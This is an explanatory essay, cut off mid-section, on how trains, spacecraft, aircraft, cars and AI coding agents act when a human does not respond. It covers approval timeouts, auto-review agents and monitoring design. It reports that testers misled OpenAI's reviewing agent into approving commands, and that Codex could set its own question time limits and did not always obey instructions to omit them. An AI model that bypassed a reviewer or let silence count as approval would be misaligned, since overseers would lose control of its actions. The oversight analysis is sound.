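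Some track has no train control. The American law covers main lines with regular passenger trains and busier freight lines that carry highly toxic materials, and regulators let railways leave out some terminal tracks where trains move slowly. In September 2016 a commuter train sped up as it entered one of these tracks at Hoboken, New Jersey, and ran through the buffers at about 21 mph, killing a woman on the concourse. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's fatigue from undiagnosed sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Engineers had planned extra train stops for a similar terminal track at Moorgate 41 years earlier.

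A train can also stay within every limit while its driver is incapacitated. If the driver collapses on a clear line at a legal speed, train control will not intervene until the next restriction, which may be many miles away. The driver or passengers may need an ambulance in the meantime. An alerter or a dead man's control is therefore still useful on a line with full train control, and the American alerter rule remained in force after 2020.

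### A camera that measures closed eyelids

Slow eyelid closure is the most promising sign of drowsiness that a camera can detect. It is usually measured by PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are closed over a minute or more. Studies in the 1990s linked high PERCLOS values to worse simulated driving and lapses of attention.

Aboukhalil describes how one device measured eye closure. Its camera photographed the driver's face under infrared light that alternated between two wavelengths. Skin reflects both about equally, but the inside of the eye absorbs more of one than the other. Subtracting one picture from the next therefore removed most of the face and left the pupils as bright spots. If the device found no bright spots, it counted the eyes as closed.

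The first version, made for lorry drivers at night, was poorly suited to locomotives. It worked only in darkness and within about an arm's length, and it registered reflections from a driver's glasses as open eyes. It also could not distinguish closed eyes from an empty seat. The manufacturer then built a prototype for trains. In a bench test in the dark, with people who kept still, it recognised closed eyes 83 per cent of the time and open eyes 89 per cent.

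Aboukhalil measured drivers' head movements on 13 passenger and freight trips. Drivers had turned too far for a camera to see their eyes about 6 per cent of the time, and were elsewhere in the cab for another 2 per cent. The camera system counted both as closed eyes. In his simulation, the one-minute average for eye closure in a wide-awake driver was about 15 per cent, above the 12 per cent at which the manufacturer had recommended a full alarm.

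### Requiring two devices to agree

Aboukhalil then simulated the camera together with an activity-based alerter. His simulated driver worked an eight-hour night freight run from eight in the evening until four in the morning, and fell asleep on about one trip in six. He ran it 600 times. With the camera set near the manufacturer's values, it gave about 3,100 false warnings an hour, nearly one a second. He raised the first warning to 30 per cent and compared the camera and the alerter separately with a system that gave a warning only when both did:

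| | False warnings per hour | Chance that the warning is on at a given moment while the driver sleeps | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity-based alerter | 42 | 0.61 | 29 seconds |
| Eyelid camera | 143 | 0.80 | 12 seconds |
| Both must agree | 2 | 0.58 | 31 seconds |

Aboukhalil summarizes the gain as a tenfold cut in false warnings, but at this setting the cut was closer to twentyfold. The change also led to three more missed moments in every hundred and about two seconds of delay. The detection figures look low partly because no warning can come in the first seconds of sleep.

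The arithmetic behind the gain is simple. An awake driver had the alerter's false warning on 1.2 per cent of the time and the camera's 4 per cent of the time. If the two errors have nothing to do with each other, they coincide

$$0.012 \times 0.040 = 0.00048$$

of the time, and the simulation gave 0.00044. In a real cab the errors are probably related. On a long, quiet stretch a driver may leave the controls alone and also lean back or stand up, out of the camera's view. Both devices would then be wrong together more often than the simulation allows.

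The simulation's second assumption, that a sleeping driver closes his eyes and never touches a control, matters more for the problem of reflex presses. A real driver who presses the button half asleep would keep the alerter quiet, and because both devices must agree, the camera could not raise the alarm by itself even if it detected that his eyes were shut. Combining the devices fixes the nuisance of frequent false warnings but not this weakness. It might reduce the weakness indirectly, since two false warnings an hour would give a driver far less practice at answering than 42.

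Letting either device give the warning would catch a drowsy driver who keeps pressing the button, but it would also bring back false warnings. In another of Aboukhalil's simulated scenarios, with irregular shifts, that arrangement gave 166 false warnings an hour. As a compromise, he proposed requiring both devices to agree above about 25 mph and letting either one give the warning below that speed, because this kind of alerter waits for minutes at low speeds. In the simulation, this gave seven false warnings an hour. Aboukhalil wrote that only field studies with real drivers could validate any of this.

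### Nine drivers in a simulator

Twenty years later, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested newer equipment for the Federal Railroad Administration. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine passenger train drivers in a full-size cab simulator. Each drove two legs of about two hours along the line between Delaware and northern New Jersey, in simulated darkness, at 80 mph and with no station stops. The researchers designed the drives to be dull, and several drivers said afterwards that they had struggled to stay alert.

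A single camera above the control panel recorded all nine drivers, and five also wore glasses with small cameras pointed at their eyes. Neither system gave warnings or applied the brakes, so the study tested whether the equipment could see the driver, not whether it would have prevented accidents.

The camera tracked head position well for at least 85 per cent of every trip. Pupil tracking, which was needed to determine where a driver was looking, was poor for more than half of every driver's session. The camera lost sight of faces mainly when drivers stood up or leaned back. Tired drivers do this more to stay awake, so the camera was most likely to fail when drivers were tired and monitoring was most needed.

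The longest gap in tracking a driver's head lasted 267 seconds, and five of the nine drivers had at least one gap longer than 100 seconds. A device that braked the train after a minute without a face in view would have stopped all five, although none had collapsed. But if it ignored such gaps, it would also miss a driver who had fallen to the floor, because the camera alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A pedal or an alerter could show whether the driver had collapsed, which is a better reason to combine devices than reducing false warnings.

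The camera recorded 39 occasions on which a driver's eyes stayed closed for more than five seconds, and five of more than ten seconds. At 80 mph a train covers about 1,200 feet in ten seconds. These are the study's most useful results, but the researchers had no independent measure of sleep, such as brain activity, to check them against. The counts of inattention are much less reliable, because 58 of the 64 spells in which a driver seemed to look away from the track for more than ten seconds came from drivers who were also wearing the glasses, which probably interfered with the camera.

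The glasses slipped, and drivers found them uncomfortable. In one case they registered closed eyes for more than three minutes, but the video showed that the glasses had only moved on the driver's face.

Dunn and colleagues conclude that neither system is yet suitable for use in a working cab. This conclusion applies to the equipment as tested, with one camera. The camera system can use up to eight, which should keep a moving driver in view, but the researchers thought the cost might deter railways. The sample was also small and healthy. It excluded anyone with an untreated sleep disorder, the condition behind the Hoboken crash, and the drivers arrived at seven in the morning, so few can have been as tired as the driver at Sugar Valley.

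### Objections to being watched

Most of the nine drivers accepted the camera because it was small and required no action from them. A camera that worked would be a relief after an alerter. The objection is to how the pictures are used. Dunn and colleagues note that drivers fear reprisals from managers if a camera records them breaking the rules, and that lorry drivers have resisted cameras for similar reasons.

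The record at Hinton suggests that railway managers should take this fear seriously. Crews there hid colleagues' mistakes and illnesses from a company that counted demerit points towards dismissal. Drivers who expect a camera to get them fired have a motive to defeat it, and covering a lens is easier than blocking a pedal. They might also sit still in view of the camera when standing up would keep them awake.

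One reply is to use radar, which takes no pictures. It can detect the small chest movements of a driver's breathing and heartbeat through clothing and in any light, and studies have linked slower breathing and heart rate to drowsiness. Dunn and colleagues think drivers might find radar more acceptable than a camera, but they did not test it in the cab. Radar still produces a record of when a driver seemed drowsy, which a manager could use against him.

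Another reply is to limit who receives the data. Some wristbands that track sleep show the results only to the wearer, while some monitoring glasses text or email the employer when the wearer seems dangerously tired. An eyelid camera needs only a running percentage to sound its alarm, so it could discard each picture immediately and leave managers nothing to review. Investigators would then lose evidence, including evidence of how often drivers answer an alerter half asleep.

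## Spacecraft, aircraft and cars that act when nobody answers

An alerter cannot drive, so it can only respond to a silent driver by stopping the train. An AI agent is still in control when no answer comes, and so are some other machines. A spacecraft follows stored instructions while it listens for new ones, and an automated car keeps steering while it asks the driver to take over. An aircraft with an emergency landing system is an intermediate case, because a pilot is normally in charge but the system can fly the rest of the journey without the pilot.

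### A timer that waits for commands

A command-loss timer is a spacecraft's version of the watchdog timer. On Voyager 2, the probe that NASA launched towards Jupiter and Saturn in August 1977, it works like this:

1. Each valid command restarts the timer. When controllers have nothing to change, they send a command that does nothing except restart it.
2. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft switches to its other radio receiver and listens again. If still nothing arrives, it tries other combinations of equipment.
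3. If none of them works, it carries out observations that engineers have stored on board and transmits the results to Earth.

The second step assumes that silence means a broken receiver, but in April 1978 the main receiver was working. Controllers had not sent a command for about a week, so the timer ran out and Voyager 2 switched to its backup receiver. The backup had a failed capacitor and could no longer follow a signal as its frequency drifted, so commands did not get through. Hours later the spacecraft switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. Controllers had to wait about another week for the timer to run out again and return the spacecraft to its damaged backup. Coyote PR's *Voyager 2 timeline* records only that the primary receiver failed and that the rest of the mission ran on the backup.

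The timer had reacted to a fault that did not exist. It also saved the mission, because once the main receiver had failed, no command from Earth could have switched the spacecraft to the other one.

Since then, controllers have had to calculate the frequency at which each signal will arrive, allowing for the Earth's motion and the receiver's temperature. In December 2009 they sent Voyager 2 seven timer resets, five minutes apart and at slightly different frequencies. The spacecraft received three of the resets and needed only one.

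The receiver failure also led NASA to prepare for losing all contact. Green's *Backup Mission Load* describes how engineers first stored a plan for Jupiter and Saturn. After the Jupiter flyby, they replaced it with one for Saturn and Uranus, which the spacecraft would not reach until 1986. Under the plan, the spacecraft would have collected the minimum acceptable observations, including photographs, and sent them to Earth without further commands.

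Engineers could write such a plan years ahead because they knew where the planets would be and nothing else was near the spacecraft. Voyager 2 endangers nobody, and for most of its journey it can wait for weeks and lose very little. But a flyby happens only once, and a spacecraft that waited for instructions throughout would lose the observations permanently.

Voyager 2 responds more cautiously to its own faults. In January 2020 it failed to complete a routine full turn to calibrate its magnetic field instrument, and an automatic fail-safe put it into a low-power mode (Scharping 2020, *NASA Recovers Function on Voyager 2 Spacecraft After Minor Glitch*). It stopped its scientific work but could still receive commands. A signal and its reply took about a day and a half, so the fail-safe had to act before engineers could send instructions. By 28 January engineers had switched off one high-power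 system and turned the science instruments back on, as JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* reports.

### An aircraft that lands without its pilot

An aircraft cannot wait long for an unresponsive pilot because it is burning fuel and the pilot may need a doctor. If the cabin has lost pressure, the pilot may also be short of oxygen. After a long period without input, some autopilots prompt the pilot to press a button, and descend into thicker air if there is no response. The thicker air may let the pilot recover and take over again, whereas braking a train does not help its driver recover.

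In 2019 Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, announced a system called Autoland that goes further and lands the aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, and SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describe the sequence:

1. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself because the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft.
2. The system takes full control and chooses an airport and a route.
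3. It flies there and sends automatic radio messages to air traffic controllers.
4. It lands and gives the passengers instructions for getting out.

Regulators first certified Garmin's Autoland in May 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, but it has only one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. A workshop had fitted Autoland to the 1984 aircraft ten months earlier, according to King Air Magazine. The system activated itself, chose an airport near Denver and landed the aircraft safely.

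The operator said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious throughout. They let the system continue because the flying conditions were complex, as FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports, and they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Early reports misdescribed what had happened, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. The US aviation regulator said that the pilot had lost contact with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса* ("Autopilot lands a plane without human intervention for the first time"), attributes the confusion to the system's automatic radio message, which mentioned an incapacitated crew.

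In Autoland's only recorded use, falling cabin pressure activated the system, and the pilots were not unresponsive. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can find an airport and reach it, but one success can't show whether it works 99 times in 100 or four times in five. The landing also doesn't show whether Autoland can recognise an unconscious pilot. The account of the pilots' condition comes from their own company, but it is believable because they left the aircraft unaided. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. People can breathe at that height without cabin pressure, so the aircraft was probably otherwise in working order.

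The false radio message seems to have done little harm, since controllers would have cleared the way for the aircraft anyway. But the system had measured only a loss of pressure, and it reported a conclusion about the crew. A controller who believes that everyone on board is unconscious has little reason to keep calling the pilots, who may have information the controller needs.

### A car that asks the driver to take over

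The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and keep opposing traffic physically apart. If the system needs the driver, it must follow this sequence:

1. Before an event it can foresee, such as a motorway exit, the system must ask early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. If it meets roadworks or missing lane markings without warning, it must ask as soon as it detects them.
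2. It asks with a visible signal and a sound or vibration. It also suspends whatever the driver was doing on the car's own screens.
3. Within four seconds it must make the request more insistent and add a warning that the driver can feel. The car keeps driving itself meanwhile and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it.
4. If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
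5. The hazard lights stay on and the car does not move again without the driver. He cannot use the system again until he has restarted the engine.

After a severe failure, the system may skip the ten-second wait. Unlike a penalty brake, the manoeuvre ends if the driver takes over.

The braking formula for trains gives the distance. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), the highest speed that the regulation allows, with the shortest wait and steady braking at the limit, it is

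$$d = 36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

A car at 130 km/h must ask its driver to take over at least 524 metres before an exit that it cannot handle, and at 60 km/h the distance is about 200 metres. As in train control, the distance is measured back from the hazard.

On a train with a sleeping driver, nobody is driving during the first part of that distance. In the car, the system keeps steering and monitoring the traffic for those 361 metres, so waiting is less dangerous. It still carries some risk, since the system may have asked for help because it was losing track of the lane.

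The limit of 4 metres per second squared is less than half the deceleration a car can achieve, presumably to protect the drivers behind, since stopping on a motorway creates a new hazard. The original regulation reduced that hazard by limiting these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice meant mostly traffic jams. In June 2022 the UN's vehicle rules forum raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes, according to WP.29's *UN R157* (2022). The regulators made the higher speed depend on a better fallback, so a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the minimum-risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

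Even a capable car must sometimes stop in its own lane. It may change lanes during the manoeuvre only if doing so reduces the risk. Under the regulation, such a lane change should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared, slightly above the limit of 3.0 for an ordinary lane change.

### Weights on steering wheels

Most cars that steer themselves today have simpler systems that require the driver to watch the road all the time. UN Regulation No. 171 covers these systems and describes them as able to perform only parts of the driving task. Many of these systems check on the driver by measuring the slight turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

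Drivers have defeated these checks by hanging a weight on one side of the steering wheel or wedging an object into it, and sellers have offered weights made for the purpose. The sensor measures force, which a weight can supply steadily, just as a brick can hold down a locomotive pedal.

Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse and tampering, and its own check on the driver is harder to satisfy. The system must find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and, after at most 15 seconds, asks him to take over. If a system used the full 30 and 15 seconds and then waited the minimum ten seconds for a response, a car driving itself at 130 km/h would travel more than two kilometres after its driver fell asleep.

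Aboukhalil's simulation gave the fewest false warnings when both devices had to detect sleep. The regulation instead requires a system with only two checks to warn the driver as soon as either one stops finding signs that he is available. This should catch more sleeping drivers but also cause more false warnings. Monitoring is also easier in a car than in a cab, where the camera lost track of drivers who stood up. A car driver wears a seat belt, and the system must ask him to take over if he unfastens it or leaves the seat for more than a second.

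Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel counts as a reply to a request only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because he is looking at the road ahead. This is close to what the NTSB wanted from a cognitive alerter, except that the driver doesn't have to solve a puzzle. The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

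### What makes a stopping place safe

| Machine | Risk of carrying on as before | What it does instead | When that is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 2 | Small, except during a flyby | Changes receivers and keeps listening, then follows a stored plan | The receiver works and nobody has sent a command |
| Aircraft with Autoland | Fuel runs out and the pilot goes untreated | Lands at an airport | No suitable runway is in range, or the crew knows a better one |
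| Car under Regulation 157 | It may reach a hazard within seconds | Stops on the shoulder or in its lane | Fast traffic is close behind, or the car is just past a bend |

A train can usually stop safely on the open line because signals keep other trains away from it. A car that stops on a motorway has no such protection, and an aircraft that shut down its engines when it lost contact with the pilot would crash.

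UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026. The rules should take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A vehicle with no driver to ask must bring itself to a safe stop, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. Under UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but how it gets there depends on the situation and the system's abilities.

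The experts had not settled what makes a stopping place unsafe. In April 2026 the engineering standards body SAE commented in *ADS* (2026) that the draft rules did not define an unsafe place to stop or require a report when a vehicle had stopped in one. If regulators receive reports only of failures to stop, they will learn little about vehicles that stop in unsafe places.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the day of the Colorado landing, put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm. The company said that so many cars sent requests at once that some answers came late, which added to the congestion. One car can wait on a quiet street without much trouble, but that evening many cars were waiting in the road at crowded junctions for the same staff.

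## How AI agents handle an unanswered request

The Waymo cars had staff on duty to answer them. An AI agent more often sends its request to a single person, who may have started the agent so they could do something else. The software needs a rule for when that person doesn't reply, and this rule varies widely between products.

### Longer runs and frequent requests

Most stretches of agent work are still short. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, so the user is probably still at the screen. But the longest stretches grew quickly. The length that only one in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled by mid-February, or because people had gone back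 from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

Rare events add up in a widely used product. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Even if each session had only one stretch of work, a rate of one very long stretch in a thousand would mean about 400 of them. The study counted only interactive sessions, so it left out agents that run on a schedule with nobody at the keyboard.

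Agents also need permission often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company's programming agent. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in one chosen folder and run commands inside a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. It must ask before it does anything else, such as opening a network connection. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 fell outside the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval.

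That is about one action in 14. If the requests came at random, the chance of an agent getting through 100 actions without needing anyone would be

$$(1 - 0.072)^{100} \approx 0.0006$$

or less than one in a thousand. Requests probably come in bunches, for instance while an agent installs software, so the real chance is higher. Even so, an agent left alone for an evening with these settings would usually reach a request early on.

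### One request from start to finish

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program, makes the steps easy to follow. Temporal sells software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. Like the overnight clean-up, the sample's test request involves a deletion, in this case of all the test data in a working database.

1. **Proposed action:** a language model reads the request and proposes what to do.
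2. **Gate:** if the action seems safe, the program carries it out. If it seems risky, the program holds it for a person.
3. **Saved state:** the program gives the request a number and records that it is waiting. It uses no computing power while it waits, and its timer survives a crash.
4. **Notification:** the sample prints a message in the terminal window where the program is running. A real system would send an email or a chat message.
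5. **Reply:** the person's decision comes back with the request's number, and the program accepts it only if the number matches the request it is holding.
6. **Timeout:** after five minutes without a decision, the run ends with a timeout result and the action does not happen.

Without the number in the fifth step, a late approval meant for one deletion could authorize the next one.

The administrator also needs information to base her decision on. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends saving the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before the notification goes out. She should be able to read all of this where she approves or refuses the action. AWS warns that the review becomes a formality if the message names only the proposed action.

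The second step decides whether anyone gets a request at all. AWS recommends using fixed rules for this decision rather than a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because someone could have planted text in that material to make a dangerous action look harmless. Fixed rules have gaps too. In *Chapter 5* of the tutorial for Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, which covers approvals, the example rules always allow a document search, always refuse to delete a database, and require a person's approval to transfer money or send email. An action that no rule mentions, such as writing a file, goes ahead.

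### Waiting without limit

Programming agents mostly wait when they need approval for an action. In the protocol that connects OpenAI's Codex to the programs that display it, the server requests approval and pauses until the other program responds. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude works similarly. When the agent needs permission or has a question, it calls a function in the developer's application and pauses until that function returns an answer.

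With this arrangement, the application's developer has to decide how to treat a missing reply. The same is true of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which leaves timeouts to the calling application.

If the developer sets no timeout, an unanswered request holds up everything that depends on the blocked action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval steps without timeouts as a common mistake, because agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It also recommends monitoring the number of waiting requests, which would reveal when nobody is reviewing them.

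An agent meant to wait indefinitely for an answer can also stop waiting by accident. In the forum thread *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, staff of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, confirmed that a question's network connection could drop after a period without traffic. The agent could then receive a message that the user had skipped the question, although the user had done nothing. The person who reported the fault worked around it by instructing agents to ignore such messages, ask again in plain text and end their turn.

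Cursor's software treated a broken connection as a decision by the user. This was the opposite of the error on Voyager 2, where a timer treated a lack of commands as a sign that the receiver was broken.

Another Cursor user, in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, described a question that stayed on the screen after it had timed out. It still appeared to accept an answer, so a person would believe they had replied, but the agent ignored whatever the user chose.

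### Denying the action

In its example, Microsoft's toolkit waits 300 seconds and then denies the action. The tutorial explains that an unanswered request "should not silently become an approval". A developer can choose to allow the action instead, but the tutorial calls this rare, since an action that didn't matter would not have needed a request.

An agent may respond to a denial by asking again. A demonstration program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, written in September 2026, deals with this. It asks the user to approve a simulated share purchase, waits five seconds and repeats the question up to five times. An answer such as "maybe" counts as no answer. After the fifth failure, the program denies the purchase and every later request that arises from the same instruction. The waits are short because the program is for live demonstrations, but denying later requests would also be useful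 with longer waits.

HiveMQ, whose software carries messages between industrial machines, offers several levels of approval, which its *Set Human Oversight* calls lanes. In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane, it asks, waits and, if no one answers, follows the fallback the operator has chosen. In the controlled lane, it acts only if a person approves.

HiveMQ's account of the controlled lane doesn't quite fit its list of defaults. When a request times out, the software looks for a fallback in the settings for the single action, then the lane, then the whole agent. If it finds none, it uses a built-in value, which is to carry out the action after five minutes. Read literally, this means an action in a controlled lane could go ahead if nobody had chosen a fallback. HiveMQ recommends setting that lane's fallback to reject, and its examples do so.

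One of those examples is a request to stop a production line that has failed its quality checks. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. Denying a request therefore does not always stop a machine, which matters to the question of whether an agent should stop when nobody responds, as a train does.

HiveMQ also suggests rejecting unanswered requests for actions that need a recorded human decision, since the log will then show a refusal. But unless the log also marks the timeout, an auditor could think a person had read the request and refused it.

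### Asking someone else

AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, and blocking the action only if that fails too. When its Step Functions service pauses for approval, it creates a token for that request, which an approval application returns with the reviewer's decision. If a time limit expires first, the service can move to a step that notifies someone else.

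Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of answering within five minutes. If any one of them can decide, the chance of a reply in time is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

which is more than double the chance with one reviewer. Microsoft's toolkit can also require several people to agree, which has the opposite effect. If two of the three must answer, the chance falls to about 0.22, lower than for a single reviewer. The extra check on a dangerous action makes a timeout more likely.

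Both calculations assume that the reviewers' absences are unrelated. At two in the morning they are all likely to be asleep, so the second and third reviewers add little. HiveMQ recommends notifying a person who is on call, or running the agent only during staffed hours. The second option prevents most unanswered requests, but the agent does no work overnight.

### Ending the run

Temporal's sample ends the whole run when the request times out. Little is lost, because the run exists to carry out one action. But an agent halfway through a night's clean-up would leave the rest undone unless its developer had saved its progress and arranged for it to resume. If the administrator first sees the request at seven, the run has already ended and her approval cannot restart it.

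Some runs end because waiting looks like a fault. AWS warns of this in AgentCore Runtime, another of its services for running agents. The service periodically checks that the program responds. If the code that waits for a person blocks the program's replies to these checks, the service ends the session after 15 minutes. This is a watchdog timer, and in this case it cannot distinguish a program that is waiting from one that has hung. Developers can avoid this by running the wait in a separate part of the program.

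### Going ahead without an answer

If nobody answers a request in HiveMQ's supervised lane, the agent usually carries out the action as if someone had approved it. HiveMQ recommends this lane for reversible actions such as adjusting a threshold. For overnight runs, it suggests, as one option, a short timeout followed by the action, but only where an unapproved action would be tolerable. The request then does little more than give an available person a chance to object.

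The wording of a request can hide even the operator's chance to prevent an action. In one of HiveMQ's supervised examples, the agent tells the operator "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate. According to HiveMQ, the agent hasn't yet made the change and is waiting for a reply. An operator who reads the past tense may not realise that an answer could still prevent it.

Claude Code briefly went ahead by default too when users didn't respond. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version that, according to Alders (2026) in *Claude Code*, gave users 60 seconds to answer a request for input before the agent could continue without them. Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.198*, list new notifications for background sessions that need input but don't mention this change.

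Thariq, the Anthropic developer responsible for the question tool, explained the change on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. He said users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that feedback on the timer inside the company had been good. He apologised and said the timer should have been off by default and mentioned in the release notes. One user replied that the blocking was a real problem. They had left Claude Code on a project that should have run for hours, and returned to find it had stopped early on to ask a question.

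Version 2.1.200 of Claude Code reversed the default, so questions now stay open unless the user sets an idle timeout. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code* explains that when the time runs out, the agent takes whichever option is selected in the dialog. The setting works only in a user's personal settings file, so a project's shared settings cannot impose it on a team.

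The timer applied to the tool Claude Code uses to ask questions, such as which database a new project should use. Claude Code requests permission to run commands separately. Thariq wrote that he had not really intended the question tool as a safety gate, but that some users had come to treat it as one. Their view is understandable, since choosing the wrong database can do as much harm as running the wrong command.

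Codex has a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) reports that a question can carry an optional time limit, after which the program displaying it may settle the question without the user. As of 31 July, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off. Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, which sells connections between agents and other software, so the report is second-hand, though it cites OpenAI's documentation. The report covers questions in Plan mode, where Codex works out a plan with the user. *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, confirms that the question dialog was normally available only in that mode.

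In Codex, the model can include a time limit when it asks a question, so the agent may determine whether silence will count as an answer. Mercer suggests instructing Codex to leave the limit out and adding a small program that removes it before the question appears. The program is more dependable than the instruction, which some users found Codex did not always follow.

### Letting a program answer first

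Developers have also reduced the number of requests that reach a person. In OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, a separate agent decides whether Codex may carry out an action outside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person would receive three requests in 10,000 actions instead of 720. By the same calculation as before, an agent would have about a 97 per cent chance of completing 100 actions without asking a person.

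A program can answer a request quickly and still get it wrong. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on invented cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 90.3 per cent of them and let the rest through. The researchers say that testers also misled it into approving commands, and that it does not guarantee security. OpenAI ends the run after repeated denials to keep Codex from trying variations of an action until the reviewer accepts one.

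Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), it lets apparently safe actions proceed, blocks risky ones and directs the agent to another approach. It asks the user only if the agent is repeatedly blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the mode will become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Version 2.1.200 renamed the older mode, in which the user approves each action, from "default" to "Manual".

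With Auto mode and Auto-review, fewer requests need an answer from the user. Those that remain are likely to be the difficult ones, and Codex still has to pause for an answer if the user is away.

### How often people reply, and how fast

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, and describes users who stop paying close attention after many prompts. The approval rate alone cannot show whether users were paying attention, because attentive users would also approve most requests from a competent agent.

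The figure is also little help in estimating how many prompts went unanswered. If the 93 per cent is a share of all prompts, at most 7 per cent went unanswered, and probably fewer, since the remainder must include some refusals. If it is a share of answered prompts only, any number could have gone unanswered.

OpenAI's approval rate of about 99 per cent is the rate at which the reviewing agent approved actions outside the sandbox. It does not measure how often people would have replied.

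The 93 per cent figure also does not describe everyone who uses Claude Code. Anthropic's study of run lengths found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions, so some of them are watching the agent without receiving any requests. People who still receive prompts have chosen to keep them, and may be more cautious than the rest.

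Temporal, Microsoft and HiveMQ all use a five-minute timeout as a default or an example. Microsoft says this gives a person time to review the request without leaving the agent waiting forever. Published figures on how long people take to reply, or how many requests are never answered, are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge whether five minutes is long enough.

Many organisations could use records they already have to measure how quickly people reply to requests and how many go unanswered. AWS recommends logging when each notification went out, when the reply came and who sent it. The time between notification and reply would give the reply time for each answered request, and the entries without a reply would give the share that went unanswered. The logs would need to separate working hours from nights and weekends, because an average over the whole week would hide the difference between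 an administrator's replies within a minute when she is awake and her lack of replies when she is asleep.

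## Whether an unanswered agent should stop as a train does

Railways have one fallback for a driver who does not respond, which is to brake the train. The makers of AI agents have not settled on one. The case for copying the railways depends on whether their reasoning holds for agents:

1. A driver who does not respond may be incapacitated.
2. A train that keeps running with nobody in control may kill people.
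3. Stopping the train costs a delay and little else.
4. So the device should stop the train.

The argument works even if most unresponsive drivers are fine. Suppose that one alarm in 100,000 sounds for a driver who has collapsed, and that an alert driver misses one alarm in 10,000 because he is out of his seat. The share of missed alarms that come from a collapsed driver is then

$$\frac{0.00001}{0.00001 + 0.0001} \approx 0.09$$

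Ten of every eleven penalty brakes would stop a train whose driver was fit. The railway should still use the device, because a needless stop delays the train by minutes and a missed collapse can kill people. Most of the argument therefore depends on a stop doing little harm.

### What silence means

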